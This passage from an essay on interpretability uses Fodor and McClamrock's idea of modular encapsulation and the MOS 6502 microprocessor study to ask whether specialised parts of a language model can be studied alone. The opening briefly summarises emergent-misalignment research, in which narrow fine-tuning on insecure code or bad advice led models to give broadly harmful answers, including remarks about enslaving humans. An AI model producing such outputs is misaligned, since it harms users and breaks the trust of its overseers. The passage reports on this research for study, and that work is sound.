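A follow-up study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner and colleagues, 2025), obtained similar effects with other narrow training data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport. Another, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Anna Soligo and colleagues, 2025), found a direction in the activity of one such model. Removing that direction from models trained on different bad advice also greatly reduced their harmful answers. So a change with very broad effects may travel through a narrow channel, as in the example of the department's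 short report to the dean.

Han and colleagues suggest that specialised neurons help a model learn about one domain without overwriting what it has learned about another. Betley and colleagues' result shows that any such protection is incomplete, since training on code changed how the model wrote about people. But their result concerns learning, which makes lasting changes to a model's parameters. Such a change is more like growing up among right-angled buildings than like finding out that two lines are equal. To test whether a part is encapsulated while it works, we need to keep the parameters fixed and change only the information in the current text.

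### Looking for the messages

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a workspace-like set of representations in a trained network. Their result is more directly relevant to encapsulation than Han and colleagues' result, because it concerns how information becomes available to different parts of the network.

The running total in a transformer reaches every later component, but unlike the workspace in Baars's theory, it can carry many pieces of information at once. To support McClamrock's picture, researchers would have to show that specialised parts get most of the information they use from other domains through a small set of shared representations. Showing only that such a set exists would not be enough, because the same parts could also exchange information by other routes.

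A researcher could test this in one of Han and colleagues' models. The physical-reasoning neurons presumably need an object's weight, size and material from the parts of the model that process the text. Saha and colleagues' method might identify the directions in the model's activity that carry these properties. The researcher could leave those directions intact and replace everything else that reaches the physical-reasoning neurons with values from an unrelated text. Hanna and colleagues do something similar with the connections outside a circuit.

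If the model still predicted correctly which shelves would break, then the neurons needed only those few quantities for this task. A harder test would add a remark like the one about Maria's exaggerating. If the replacement then caused mistakes, we would know that the physical-reasoning neurons used information about the person as well as the box.

### When a part can be studied alone

The arithmetic subroutine is easy to study alone because its inputs are few and known. If part of a language model has the same property, an explanation of it should still hold when the subject changes. But if that part can also respond to hundreds of other quantities, an explanation based on a few test problems may fail when any of those quantities changes.

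Specialisation alone does not provide this. Suppose researchers find a group of neurons that matters only for questions about physics. They know where to look if the model gets physics wrong, and they can disable the group without much damage to the model's grammar. But they can't predict the group's output without knowing its input. A remark about politics earlier in the text might change that output.

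Labels can also mislead researchers. McClamrock borrows Haugeland's term "de-interpreted" for a representation, such as the image of Fido, that loses its old meaning and gets a new one when it enters the visual system. A researcher who found this representation there and labelled it "Fido" would wrongly expect its effects in the visual system to depend on facts about Fido, such as his fear of thunder.

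The same could happen in a language model. Researchers often label a direction in a model's activity after reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Suppose one direction responds to plural nouns, and the part of the model that handles grammar uses it to choose between "is" and "are". Another part might use the same signal as evidence that there is more than one suspect in a detective story. "Plural noun" would be a good label for the first use but would not explain the second. To label a representation reliably, researchers would have to check how each part of the model uses it.

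Betley and colleagues' experiment shows the consequences of getting this wrong. "Insecure code" accurately described the training examples, but it would not have led anyone to expect the model's remarks about enslaving humans. The comparison with the security class led to a better description because it kept the code the same and changed its purpose.

### A microprocessor whose design was known

McClamrock warned in 1989 that a mind might have separable parts and still be very hard to take apart, because "the system comes as a package" and psychologists can't easily intervene between the parts. If information can pass from one part to another, it is hard to study either of them alone. Psychologists have to work indirectly, from reaction times, common mistakes and the effects of brain damage. According to McClamrock, Fodor told him in conversation that this practical problem was his real worry.

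Researchers who study language models can intervene wherever they like, which avoids part of the problem, but complete access does not guarantee understanding. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but the map was not enough to explain how the worm behaves. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) cite this example and recommend that researchers work at all three of Marr's levels instead of concentrating on the physical one.

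Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. The chip has about 3,500 transistors, which act as tiny switches. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its "behaviours".

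They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Roughly 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and about as many could be disabled without affecting any. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, so a neuroscientist who did not know how the chip worked might have concluded that it had transistors specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

The chip has no transistors dedicated to a single game. Each transistor contributes to a simple operation, such as adding two digits or storing a value, and disabling it can stop one game that needs that operation in a way the others do not. Jonas and Kording also tried other methods, such as looking for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen and analysing patterns of activity across the whole chip. These methods revealed regularities, but not how the chip processed information.

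The chip meets McClamrock's conditions very well. It has separate parts for arithmetic, storage and interpreting instructions, and only certain signals pass between them. Jonas and Kording could also record and change anything they liked. So his warning applies even when an investigator can intervene between the parts but does not know where they begin and end or what they do.

Han and colleagues' method is less likely to produce this kind of mistake. They tested each group of neurons on tasks other than the one used to find it, with at least eight tasks in each domain. A supposed *Donkey Kong* transistor would probably fail a similar test, since we have no reason to expect it to matter for other games about climbing ladders. But the four domains came from research on the brain, and a model's own divisions might be different. Neurons that seem to be for social reasoning might do something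 more general that social problems require, such as tracking which of two people did what to the other.

An engineer studying the 6502 could avoid the mistake by working out what signals pass between its parts. If she suspected that a group of transistors added numbers, she could supply pairs of numbers, change the signals elsewhere on the chip, and check that the output was still their sum. She could then treat the group as an adder in any game, including one she had never seen. No comparable test has yet identified all the inputs to the specialised neurons that Han and colleagues found.
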